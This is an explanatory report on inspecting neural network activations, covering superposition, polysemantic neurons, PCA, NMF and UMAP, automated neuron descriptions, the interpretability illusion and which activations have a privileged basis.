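# Inspecting neural network activations with PCA, NMF and UMAP, and when reading single neurons is enough

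## Why summarise a layer's activations before reading them?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer combines a list of numbers using weights learned in training and passes a new list to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. Any information about the input that reaches the later layers must be present in the activations in some form, so researchers in interpretability (the study of what trained networks learn and how they compute) spend much of their time studying them.

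A layer has far too many activations to look at one by one. Interpretability researchers therefore use general tools for condensing large tables of numbers, including principal component analysis (PCA), non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) and uniform manifold approximation and projection (UMAP). The practice is older than modern deep learning. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), mentions a 1991 study in which Elman applied PCA to the internal states of a simple recurrent network and followed their path as the network processed a sentence word by word.

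### The activation matrix

To study a layer, a researcher runs the network on many inputs and saves the value of every unit in the layer each time. These values form the activation matrix $X$, which has $n$ rows, one per input, and $d$ columns, one per unit. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the value of unit $j$ on input $i$. In a language model, each row corresponds to a single token (a word or a piece of a word) in its context, so the word "bank" will usually have rather different rows in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans.

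Each column of this table holds one unit's activations over all the inputs, and each row holds the whole layer's response to one input. We can picture each row as a point in a $d$-dimensional space, called the activation space, and the whole table as a cloud of $n$ points.

In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the researcher has to choose where to take the numbers from. Each token has a vector that runs through the model from the first layer to the last, and every block of the model reads from this vector and adds something to it. This running sum is the residual stream. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*,

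$$\mathbf{r}^{(i)} = \mathbf{r}^{(i-1)} + \mathbf{a}^{(i)} + \mathbf{m}^{(i)}$$

where $\mathbf{r}^{(i)}$ is the residual stream after layer $i$, $\mathbf{a}^{(i)}$ is the output of the attention block, which moves information between tokens, and $\mathbf{m}^{(i)}$ is the output of the MLP block (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token separately.

The MLP block also has an inside. It spreads its input over a wider hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function to each hidden value on its own, and then projects the result back down to the width of the residual stream. For OpenAI's GPT-2 models, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, give the activation of hidden unit $j$ as

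$$h_j = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_j)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the residual stream after a normalising step, $\mathbf{w}_j$ and $b_j$ are the unit's learned weights and offset, and $\sigma$ is a function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to roughly zero. Newer models such as Meta's Llama 3 use a gated version, which multiplies the output of $\sigma$ by a second weighted sum of $\mathbf{x}$, still separately for each unit.

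A transformer has at least three activation matrices per layer: one from the residual stream $\mathbf{r}$, one from the MLP activations $\mathbf{h}$, and one from the MLP outputs $\mathbf{m}$. The names of the last two are easy to confuse. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" only for a value that comes out of an elementwise nonlinearity, and "unit" or "dimension" for single values anywhere else. By that definition, $h_j$ is a neuron, but the entries of $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{m}$ are not. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with the neuron axes (called a privileged basis).

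Convolutional networks, which process images, need a slightly different table. Each layer has a grid of positions covering the image, with one number per channel at each position. A channel is a pattern detector that the network applies at every position with the same weights. Usually, each position gets its own row and each channel its own column, so a layer with a 14 by 14 grid and 512 channels contributes 196 rows of 512 numbers for each image.

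### How many numbers there are

GPT-2 small, the smallest language model OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by today's standards but still a common test subject. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives its dimensions: 12 transformer blocks, token vectors of 768 numbers, and a hidden layer of 3,072 units in each block. Multiplying blocks by hidden units gives 36,864 neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) counts neurons in larger models the same way. The table compares this total with those of three sizes of Llama 3.1, using layer sizes from Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

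| Model | Layers | Neurons per layer | Neurons in all | Width of residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 3,072 | 36,864 | 768 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 14,336 | 458,752 | 4,096 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 28,672 | 2,293,760 | 8,192 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 53,248 | 6,709,248 | 16,384 |

Inspecting each neuron of the 8B model for one minute, eight hours a day, would take about 956 days. A minute is also not much time to read a column that may have millions of entries. Gurnee and colleagues computed statistics for the 98,304 neurons of GPT-2 medium over 100 million tokens, for which the full activation matrix would have about 9.8 trillion entries.

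### Features, directions and polysemantic neurons

Reading a layer neuron by neuron is hard because there are so many neurons, and because many of them don't stand for one recognisable thing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated features.

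The word "feature" is hard to define. Loosely, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this token is in French" or "there is a curve here". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first, "any function of the input", is too broad because it would include an arbitrary mixture of cat and car. The second, "any property that humans understand", excludes properties that a network may have found but people have not. They wrote the paper with the third in mind, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that this definition is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that changing the feature's activation should change the model's related behaviour.

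Most work on features assumes that each one corresponds to a direction in activation space. A direction is a list of $d$ numbers that specifies a mixture of units. If feature 1 has direction $W_1$ and is present with strength $x_1$, and likewise for feature 2, then the activation vector is

$$x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

The standard example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a model's input. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if there were a direction for gender. A single neuron is a special case of a direction, with a 1 in one place and zeros everywhere else. Barez and colleagues consider the assumption that concepts correspond to directions a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have found representations that don't fit it.

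### Three features in two dimensions

In a space with $d$ dimensions, only $d$ directions can all be at right angles to one another. A network that needs more features than that can still store them if it accepts directions that are not quite at right angles. This is superposition. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with colours. Suppose a layer has two units and has to represent amounts of red, green and blue. Give each colour an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between neighbours:

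- red: $(1,\ 0)$
- green: $(-0.5,\ 0.87)$
- blue: $(-0.5,\ -0.87)$

(The 0.87 is $\sqrt{3}/2$, rounded.) Neither unit corresponds to a single colour. The first is 1 for red and −0.5 for green and blue, and the second is 0 for red, positive for green and negative for blue.

To get the colours back, we take the dot product of the activation vector with each arrow (multiply matching entries and add) and replace negative results with zero. Pure green gives −0.5 for red, 1 for green and −0.5 for blue, so only green is left, at the right strength. Red and green together at full strength add up to $(0.5,\ 0.87)$, which gives 0.5 for red, 0.5 for green and −1 for blue. These are the right two colours, but at half their strength. Full red with a faint green of 0.4 gives −0.1 for green, so the green is lost entirely. These errors are the interference that comes with superposition.

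If all three colours can be present at once, different mixtures can land on the same point, and no decoder can distinguish them. Dark red, with red at 1/3 and no green or blue, lands on $(1/3,\ 0)$, and so does salmon, with red at 1 and green and blue at 2/3 each. But if at most two colours are ever present, each point in the plane belongs to only one mixture, and a better decoder than the simple filter can recover even the faint green above. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active on any one input.

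There is much more room for features in higher dimensions than in two. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied a filter of the kind above in an idealised model where each feature is on or off at random. They proved that, for well-spread directions, it identifies the active features with high probability as long as the expected number of active ones is at most of the order of $d/\log n$, where $n$ here is the number of features.

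Small networks, at least, do learn such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the final nonlinear filter never stored more features than it had dimensions, however often features were absent, and behaved much as PCA would.

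Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. If it were true, we would expect to see polysemantic neurons, but they are weak evidence for it. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats polysemanticity and superposition as related but distinct, and Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

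### What the methods return

Reading neurons one at a time is difficult because there are too many of them, and what we are looking for may be spread across several. PCA, NMF and UMAP deal with these problems in different ways. PCA returns directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. NMF returns groups of neurons that tend to be active together, with a non-negative weight for each neuron. UMAP returns a two-dimensional map on which inputs with similar activations should mostly be near each other.

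None of these is the dominant method for language models any more. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the fact that dimensionality reduction cannot find more directions than the space has dimensions. In the colour example, PCA can return at most two directions for three colours. The most popular alternative is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to reconstruct each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which can hold many more directions than the space has dimensions. SAEs take more compute because every layer needs its own, typically with more parameters than the layer itself. Sharkey and colleagues also report that replacing a model's activations with an SAE's imperfect reconstructions noticeably worsens the model's predictions. PCA and NMF are a natural first look because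 they don't need a second neural network.

These methods all describe activations, but a pattern they find may play no part in what the model does. Ablation and steering experiments test whether it has an effect. In ablation, researchers remove a component, for instance by setting a neuron to zero or to its average over a dataset, and measure how the model's output changes. In steering, they add a direction to the activations while the model runs and look for the corresponding change in behaviour.

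### Does the answer survive a rotation?

The two numbers for each colour above depend on the choice of axes, which is called a basis. A rotation is a change of axes that keeps all distances and angles. Rotating an activation matrix $X$ means replacing it with $XR$, where $R$ is a square matrix with $RR^\top = I$.

Rotating the three colour arrows together by 30 degrees moves red to $(0.87,\ 0.5)$, green to $(-0.87,\ 0.5)$ and blue to $(0,\ -1)$. The tips are still 1.73 apart and the angles are still 120 degrees, so the geometry is unchanged. But someone reading single coordinates would describe the arrows differently. Before the rotation, one coordinate was zero for red and separated green from blue. Now neither coordinate is zero for red, and the one that separates red from green is zero for blue.

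If the activation axes are rotated, PCA finds the same directions, written in the new axes. UMAP with ordinary Euclidean distance also gives the same map, apart from randomness in its layout, because it works from the distances between points. NMF needs a table without negative entries, and a rotation can make positive entries negative. Even when it doesn't, the groups that NMF finds can change. Reading neurons depends on the axes most directly, since each neuron is an axis. The results of NMF and neuron reading can therefore be meaningful only if the axes are. PCA and UMAP don't need that assumption, but they also ignore any information in the axes.

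## What does reading neurons one at a time show, and what does it miss?

The simplest way to study a layer is to take one column of the activation matrix and work out what the inputs with high values have in common. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers did this by hand for recurrent networks in 2015 and 2016 and found some units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Researchers have since made the procedure more careful, largely because first impressions of a neuron are often wrong.

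### How to read a neuron

You can start by sorting all the tokens in a large body of text by the neuron's activation and reading the top twenty or so in context. If they are all in French, a reasonable first guess is that the neuron detects French.

The top twenty examples may be a tiny and unusual part of what activates the neuron, so the next step is to look at the rest of its activation range. One way is to compute the neuron's average activation for each token in the vocabulary. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues did this in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) for neurons that seemed to respond to the names of athletes in particular sports. Most responded to anything about the sport, and the supposed hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada-related text.

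The researcher then writes a description and tests it on text that played no part in writing it. There are two ways for the description to fail. Precision is the share of the neuron's activations that fall on the described feature, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences that activate the neuron. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

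If recall is high and precision is low, the neuron responds to something broader than the description, or to several unrelated things. If precision is high and recall is low, it responds to something narrower, such as French nouns.

A good score still depends on the test set. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that picked out the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but their test set contained few other things that might activate it. When they counted raw activations, paper titles accounted for less than half, and section titles accounted for the rest.

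To see what a neuron does, rather than what activates it, we can multiply its output weights by the unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into a score for each possible next token. The result shows which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. We can also ablate the neuron, for example by fixing its activation at zero, and measure how much the model's loss (its prediction error) changes. In a model with 70 million parameters, fixing one French neuron at zero raised the loss on French text by 8% and hardly affected other text. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters and about 524,000 neurons, ablating one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. So a correct description of one neuron in a large model may explain very little of the model's behaviour.

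### What researchers found this way

Sparse probing starts from a feature and looks for its neurons. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues used linear probes that could draw on at most $k$ neurons:

$$\hat{z} = \text{sigmoid}\Big(b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j h_j\Big), \qquad |S| \le k$$

Here $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $S$ is the chosen set of neurons, and $\hat{z}$ is the estimated probability that the feature is present. A layer of 2,048 neurons has about 300 trillion sets of five, too many to try, so they first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between inputs with and without the feature, then searched among those. With $k=1$, the probe finds the single best neuron. If a probe needs a larger $k$ to do well, the feature may be spread over several neurons.

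"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" probed for over 100 features in seven Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some neurons in the middle layers seemed to be dedicated to one context, such as French text, US patents or code in the programming language Go. One of these neurons responded to the word "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use that keyword.

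The early layers looked quite different. For each of 21 compound words, such as "social security", Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that respond to the compound but not to either half in other phrases. They found many, but when they ran these neurons on more text, each one also responded to a large variety of unrelated phrases, so nearly all the distinction disappeared. However, three neurons that all responded to "social security" mostly responded to different unrelated phrases, so the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from other inputs. This is superposition in a real language model. Compound words are well suited to it because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so these features never occur together.

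Model size had a mixed effect on how closely neurons matched single features. Features such as programming languages became concentrated in fewer neurons as models grew, while parts of speech changed little. Some features may also split in larger models. A small model might have one neuron for text in capitals, where a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

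In their 2024 work on GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues looked for interpretable neurons without using labels. They compared five copies of the model trained from different random starting weights, on the hypothesis that a neuron which turns up in every copy is more likely to have a single meaning. For each neuron $i$ in one copy, they computed

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} \Big( \max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij}^{m} \Big)$$

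where $M$ is the set of the other four copies, $\rho_{ij}^m$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of copy $m$, and $\bar{\rho}_{ij}^m$ is the same with random mixtures of neurons in place of neuron $j$. They called a neuron universal if $\varrho_i$ was above 0.5, a cut-off for which they claim no principled basis. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. In GPT-2 small, 4.16% did.

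The universal neurons were often easy to interpret. Many responded to one particular word, and 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet had a neuron that responded to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens beginning with it. Others tracked the previous token, the position in the text, or a topic such as medicine. Before the nonlinearity, their activations were mostly negative with occasional large positive values, which gave them a high kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. The other neurons usually had a kurtosis of about 3, the same as a Gaussian.

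Some neurons could be understood only by their effect on the model's output. One neuron in the last layer had very large output weights but almost no direct effect on which token came next. When the researchers fixed its activation at higher values, the final normalising step shrank the differences between the tokens' scores, so the model became less certain but ranked the tokens in nearly the same order. They found this neuron by looking at its weights, and a list of the examples that activated it most would probably not have shown what it does.

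*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through training, again in five GPT-2 models. They appeared early, and over 80% of them remained universal at later checkpoints. Ablating them significantly increased the loss, so the model's predictions depend on them.

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied much bigger models, up to the 66-billion-parameter version of Meta's OPT. They recorded only whether each neuron was active, which is clearly defined in OPT because its nonlinearity turns every negative value into exactly zero. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons were never active on a varied collection of over 20 million tokens. These "dead" neurons were all in the first half of the network. Some of them may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the collection.

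Voita and colleagues searched the live neurons in the first half of the network for token detectors, which they defined as neurons with one to five tokens that account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations and that each activate it at least 95% of the time. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 of them, about 0.2% of its roughly 2.4 million neurons. Most detected variants of a single word, such as "weather" with and without a capital. More than 80% of the detectors wrote a vector to the residual stream that pointed away from the tokens they detected. They interpret this as the model removing the current word once it has to predict the next one.

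They also found neurons whose activation depended on a token's position rather than its content. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons divided the whole range of positions between them, and all ten were needed to cover it.

Some of this does not carry over directly to current models. The gated neurons in models such as Llama 3 are rarely exactly zero, so "dead" is harder to define. They can also take large negative values, so researchers have to read both ends of the range. Gurnee and colleagues concluded in 2024 that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of a network's behaviour, and many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. Arora and colleagues' work on tracing circuits through neurons has since reopened the question of whether neurons are a useful unit.

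### Descriptions written by language models

The obvious way to read hundreds of thousands of neurons is to automate the work. The best-known early attempt, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 received text excerpts with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description. A second model, the simulator, used only that description and some text to estimate the neuron's activation at each token. The description's score was the correlation between the estimated and real activations.

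Most scores were low. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of this work, reports that only 1,000 neurons, or 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. Even a correlation of 0.8 leaves about a third of the variance in a neuron's activations unexplained.

A low score could mean that the neuron has no simple description or that GPT-4 failed to find it, and there is evidence for both. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's explanations were worse than humans', and that scores improved when more capable models wrote the explanations and when GPT-4 revised its explanations after looking for counterexamples. But training the explained model with a different activation function also improved scores, which suggests that part of the difficulty comes from the neurons themselves. OpenAI also found fewer well-described neurons in larger models, a result Gurnee and colleagues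 mention when discussing why GPT-2 small has more universal neurons than GPT-2 medium.

The explainers have improved since. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), at the research lab Transluce, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to describe neurons and published its descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, they report that these descriptions are about as good as a human expert's on automated metrics. This shows fairly convincingly that the number of neurons doesn't prevent describing them all, and cost is not much of an obstacle either. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million SAE features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

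However, matching a human expert doesn't guarantee a good description. If a neuron responds to five unrelated things, an expert's one-line description will be poor too.

Researchers measure the quality of descriptions in different ways, so it is hard to tell how much descriptions have improved since 2024. Feldhus and Kopf list papers from 2025 that still use the simulator's correlation. Others measure how well a description separates activating from non-activating text, or whether changing the neuron affects the output as the description implies. A correlation of 0.8 has no fixed equivalent on these other measures. Feldhus and Kopf also criticise the simulator itself, since a high score may partly reflect the second model's ability to guess patterns. Overly broad descriptions are another known problem. If a neuron responds to "stop" only after "don't", a description that mentions only "stop"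 may still score quite well.

### Neurons with several meanings

Better explainers do not help when a neuron responds to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Towards Monosemanticity*, using a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion of the layer's activation vectors and focused on an autoencoder with 4,096 features.

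A member of the team then rated samples of neurons and features by how specifically and consistently he could interpret them. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis. The median feature scored 12, meaning he had a confident, specific hypothesis that also fitted the feature's effect on the output. The gap is large enough that the conclusion for this model would hold even if the rater was somewhat generous. But the model is very small, and its narrow layer has to represent far more features than it has neurons. The ratio of features to neurons may be less extreme in a wider layer.

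Bricken and colleagues tried to train a network whose neurons each had a single meaning, by forcing very few neurons to be active at once, but found that neurons remained polysemantic even when superposition was impossible. They explain this with a small calculation. Suppose that one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, is present at a time, and that each determines the next token. The network has one neuron, which is either on or off.

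- If the neuron turns on only for A, the network predicts A perfectly and has to guess among three options the rest of the time. The average loss is $\frac{3}{4} \ln 3 \approx 0.82$.
- If it turns on for A and for B, the network always has to guess between two options. The average loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. The calculation is for cross-entropy loss, which language models are trained with, so making activations sparser is unlikely to solve the problem alone.

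Giving a neuron several descriptions partly addresses this problem, but Feldhus and Kopf report that most methods still assign only one. A more common response is to describe SAE features instead, as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) does by adapting the same kind of automatic pipeline. However, Feldhus and Kopf cite a 2025 study by Smith and others in which SAE features did worse than ordinary linear probes.

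### The interpretability illusion

A neuron can also seem to have one clear meaning when it does not. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran BERT, an early language model from Google, on sentences from four datasets. They took the final layer's 768-entry vector for the marker at the start of each sentence, then read the ten sentences with the highest value for a given entry. They call these entries neurons, but the entries have no nonlinearity of their own, so they are coordinates as this report uses the term.

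In text from the question-and-answer site Quora, coordinate 221 activated most strongly on sentences asking about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, it activated most strongly on sentences that began with dates and described historical events. In a collection of novels, the top sentences were about people taking things out of pockets and cases. Anyone who used only one of these datasets would have arrived at a convincing but wrong description of the coordinate.

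The researchers then had annotators judge sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in the top examples for 20 of 25 coordinates (80%), but in only 14% of the random sets. Random directions did as well as coordinates. On average, a coordinate had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

This is partly because each dataset covers a small region of the space of possible sentences. A simple classifier could identify with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from, using only its vector. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the furthest sentences in any direction tend to resemble one another, even when the direction is meaningless. People are also good at seeing patterns. One annotator found a pattern in 56% of the sets and another in 92%.

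The coordinates did carry some stable information. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a coordinate's value increased. This was true for 23% to 30% of word-coordinate pairs within a single dataset, and for 1.9% in all four datasets. The 1.9% is far more than expected by chance, but most of the trends visible in one dataset were specific to it.

Neurons in the strict sense have a similar problem. One of the compound-word neurons that Gurnee and colleagues studied responded to many different phrases in a sample of 300 million tokens. On 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of its top 20 examples were the same fragment, from German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 examples would have thought the neuron responded to a single German word.

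Using several datasets and sampling the whole range of activations helps a good deal, and newer scoring methods already sample across that range. Neuronpedia, a website with data on neurons and SAE features, describes a test called fuzzing, in which a language model sees text with some tokens highlighted and judges whether they fit the description of the neuron or feature. The activating examples come from different quantiles of the activation range, so a description that fits only the strongest activations should score poorly.

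A random sample can also miss a neuron's rarer responses. A neuron that responds to French might also respond to something that occurs once in a billion tokens, which the sample would almost certainly not contain. To look for such cases, Gurnee and colleagues suggest reading the neuron's top examples in text where the described feature is unexpected, such as code that strongly activates a French neuron. Even with this check, they do not claim to have proved that any neuron has only one meaning.

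### Information spread over many units

Information about a single property can also be spread over many neurons, which is a bigger problem for some properties than for others. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), which also used probes, found that information about verbs was spread over many neurons, while information about interjections depended on only a few.

Even when a probe finds a small set of good units, the model may not use the information in them, as Antverg and Belinkov (2021) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. They studied grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender in a multilingual version of BERT. Like Bolukbasi and colleagues, they call coordinates "neurons", and each layer again has 768. They ranked the coordinates by importance for each property in three ways, two of which used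 probes.

Ablation told them little. They could usually set 200 to 400 of the 768 coordinates to zero without changing the word the model predicted. A different intervention worked much better. To turn a word with property $z$ (say, masculine) into one with property $z'$ (feminine), they shifted the top-ranked coordinates towards the average for $z'$:

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha_j \big( q_j(z') - q_j(z) \big)$$

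Here $q_j(z)$ is the average value of coordinate $j$ over words with property $z$, and $\alpha_j$ is larger for coordinates higher in the ranking. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 coordinates made the model predict the same word with the wrong gender 37% of the time. Setting 50 coordinates from the same ranking to zero never caused this error.

In the tabulated examples, the effect levelled off after 30 to 150 coordinates had been changed, which reading a single coordinate would not have revealed. The ranking that gave the best probes for small sets of coordinates was generally the worst for changing the model's predictions. Ranking by difference in averages, without a probe, changed predictions most effectively.

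Researchers can also read small groups of neurons instead of single ones, as sparse probing does with larger values of $k$, but the groups need interpreting too. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a feature for living female footballers. A probe might need three neurons for it because the feature is in superposition, or because the model has one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for football. In the second case, each neuron makes sense by itself, and the researcher has chosen a feature that combines them.

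It is also unclear how far the BERT results apply to neurons inside an MLP block, because a property that needs 50 coordinates in one set of axes might need far fewer in another.

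## What is a privileged basis, and which activations have one?

Each number in an activation vector gives the vector's position along one axis. A layer has a privileged basis if its architecture or training treats these axes differently from rotated axes. This can encourage features to line up with the axes, so it may be worth reading single numbers. Without a privileged basis, we have no reason to expect a single number to mean more than any other weighted sum of the layer's values.

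In an early use of the term, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) wrote in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the residual stream has no privileged basis. We could rotate it, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues described how an activation function that acts on each unit separately makes the axes special, which may encourage features to align with them. They argue that asking whether a neuron is interpretable only makes sense if its basis is privileged.

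We can use algebra to determine whether an architecture treats its axes differently, but we need experiments to find out whether features line up with those axes. The early experiments seemed to contradict each other.

### Why linear layers leave the axes arbitrary

Suppose one matrix, $W_1$, writes a hidden vector $\mathbf{h} = W_1\mathbf{x}$, and another, $W_2$, reads it, with no nonlinearity in between. Now take any rotation $R$. Since $R^\top R$ is the identity, we can insert it between the two matrices:

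$$W_2 W_1 \mathbf{x} = W_2 R^\top R\, W_1 \mathbf{x} = (W_2 R^\top)(R W_1)\,\mathbf{x}$$

The right-hand side describes a network with different weights, $RW_1$ and $W_2R^\top$. It gives the same output for every input, but its hidden vector is $R\mathbf{h}$ instead of $\mathbf{h}$. If $R$ is a rotation by 45 degrees, the hidden vector $(1, -1)$ becomes $(1.41,\ 0)$, so its individual coordinates change considerably, as they did for the colour arrows. The loss depends only on the outputs, so it is the same for both networks.

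The same argument works for the whole residual stream. We multiply the token embeddings and every matrix that writes to the stream by $R$, and every matrix that reads from it by $R^\top$ on the other side. Because the stream is a sum, rotating each term rotates the whole stream. The $R^\top$ undoes this rotation, so every block receives the same input as before.

Elhage and colleagues make this argument for word embeddings, using any invertible matrix $M$ in place of $R$ and putting $M^{-1}$ in the weights that follow. $M$ can stretch the space as well as rotate it, so in a purely linear network even the angles between features are arbitrary. PCA and UMAP give equivalent results after a rotation, but not after a stretch. Transformers allow less freedom in choosing $M$, because they normalise the residual stream by its overall size before each block, and a stretch generally changes that size.

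### What a nonlinearity changes

The simplest common activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. It sends $(1, -1)$ to $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate $(1, -1)$ by 45 degrees, we get $(1.41,\ 0)$, which has no negative entry, so ReLU does nothing to it. Rotating back gives $(1, -1)$ again. The result therefore depends on the axes in which we apply the function:

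$$R^\top\, \text{ReLU}(R\,\mathbf{h}) \neq \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{h})$$

Unlike in the linear case, adjusting the next matrix generally can't make up for the difference. In the original axes, ReLU sends $(1, -1)$ to $(1, 0)$ and a second vector, $(0, -2)$, to $(0, 0)$, so the two remain distinct. The rotation turns them into $(1.41,\ 0)$ and $(1.41,\ -1.41)$, respectively. ReLU then sends both to $(1.41,\ 0)$, so no later matrix can separate them.

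Some changes to a ReLU layer leave the network's output the same. We can reorder its neurons, or multiply one neuron's input weights by a positive number and divide its output weights by the same number. Neither change mixes neurons, so each neuron keeps its meaning.

This explains why the axes are special, but not why features would line up with them. The absolute value of a feature, one of Elhage and colleagues' toy tasks, gives a simple reason. Two ReLU neurons can compute it:

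$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

This works because the bend in each neuron's response is at $x = 0$. If a neuron receives $x_1 + x_2$ instead, the position of the bend for $x_1$ depends on $x_2$. For example, when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, the neuron receives zero and does not respond to either. A network that has to compute a nonlinear function of one feature therefore does best if some neuron receives that feature with little else mixed in.

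### Which activations have a privileged basis

The table applies these arguments to the main places where researchers might record a model's activations. It covers only what follows from the architecture.

| Activations | Privileged basis? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens, as vectors with a single 1 | Yes | Each entry stands for one item in the vocabulary |
| Channels of a ReLU convolutional layer | Yes | ReLU acts on each channel separately |
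| MLP activations, GELU or gated | Yes | The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately |
| SAE latents (the SAE's hidden units) | Yes | An elementwise nonlinearity, often with a sparsity penalty |
| Attention patterns | Yes | Each entry belongs to one pair of token positions |
| Output logits (scores for the next token) | Yes | Each entry belongs to one possible token |
| Residual stream | No, apart from a small effect of LayerNorm | Blocks read and write it through matrices |
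| MLP outputs and attention outputs | No | A matrix produces them and the stream adds them up |
| Attention values | No, within each head | Only matrices and weighted sums act on them |
| Attention queries and keys | Partly, with rotary position encoding | The encoding singles out planes, not axes |

GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, is a smooth version of ReLU, and the same test works for it. GELU sends $(1, -1)$ to about $(0.84,\ -0.16)$, but rotating the same vector by 45 degrees, applying GELU and rotating back gives about $(0.92,\ -0.92)$.

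Gated MLPs, such as those in Llama 3, multiply two vectors entry by entry. This multiplication would privilege the axes even without an activation function. For example, multiplying $(1, -1)$ by itself in this way gives $(1, 1)$, but doing the same in axes rotated by 45 degrees and then rotating back gives $(1.41,\ -1.41)$.

A penalty in the training loss can also privilege a basis. Elhage and colleagues mention L1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the activations' absolute values. The vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0.71,\ 0.71)$ both have length 1, but their L1 penalties are 1 and 1.41, so training favours activations that lie along the axes. Many sparse autoencoders use both this penalty and a ReLU.

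Attention values are the vectors that an attention head copies from one token to another. Token $i$ receives $\sum_j A_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j$, where $A_{ij}$ is the weight the head gives to token $j$ and $\mathbf{v}_j$ is that token's value vector. The sum mixes tokens but not coordinates, so rotating all the value vectors rotates the sum in the same way, and the head's output matrix can undo the rotation. The rotation can't mix coordinates from different heads, because each head has its own weights $A_{ij}$.

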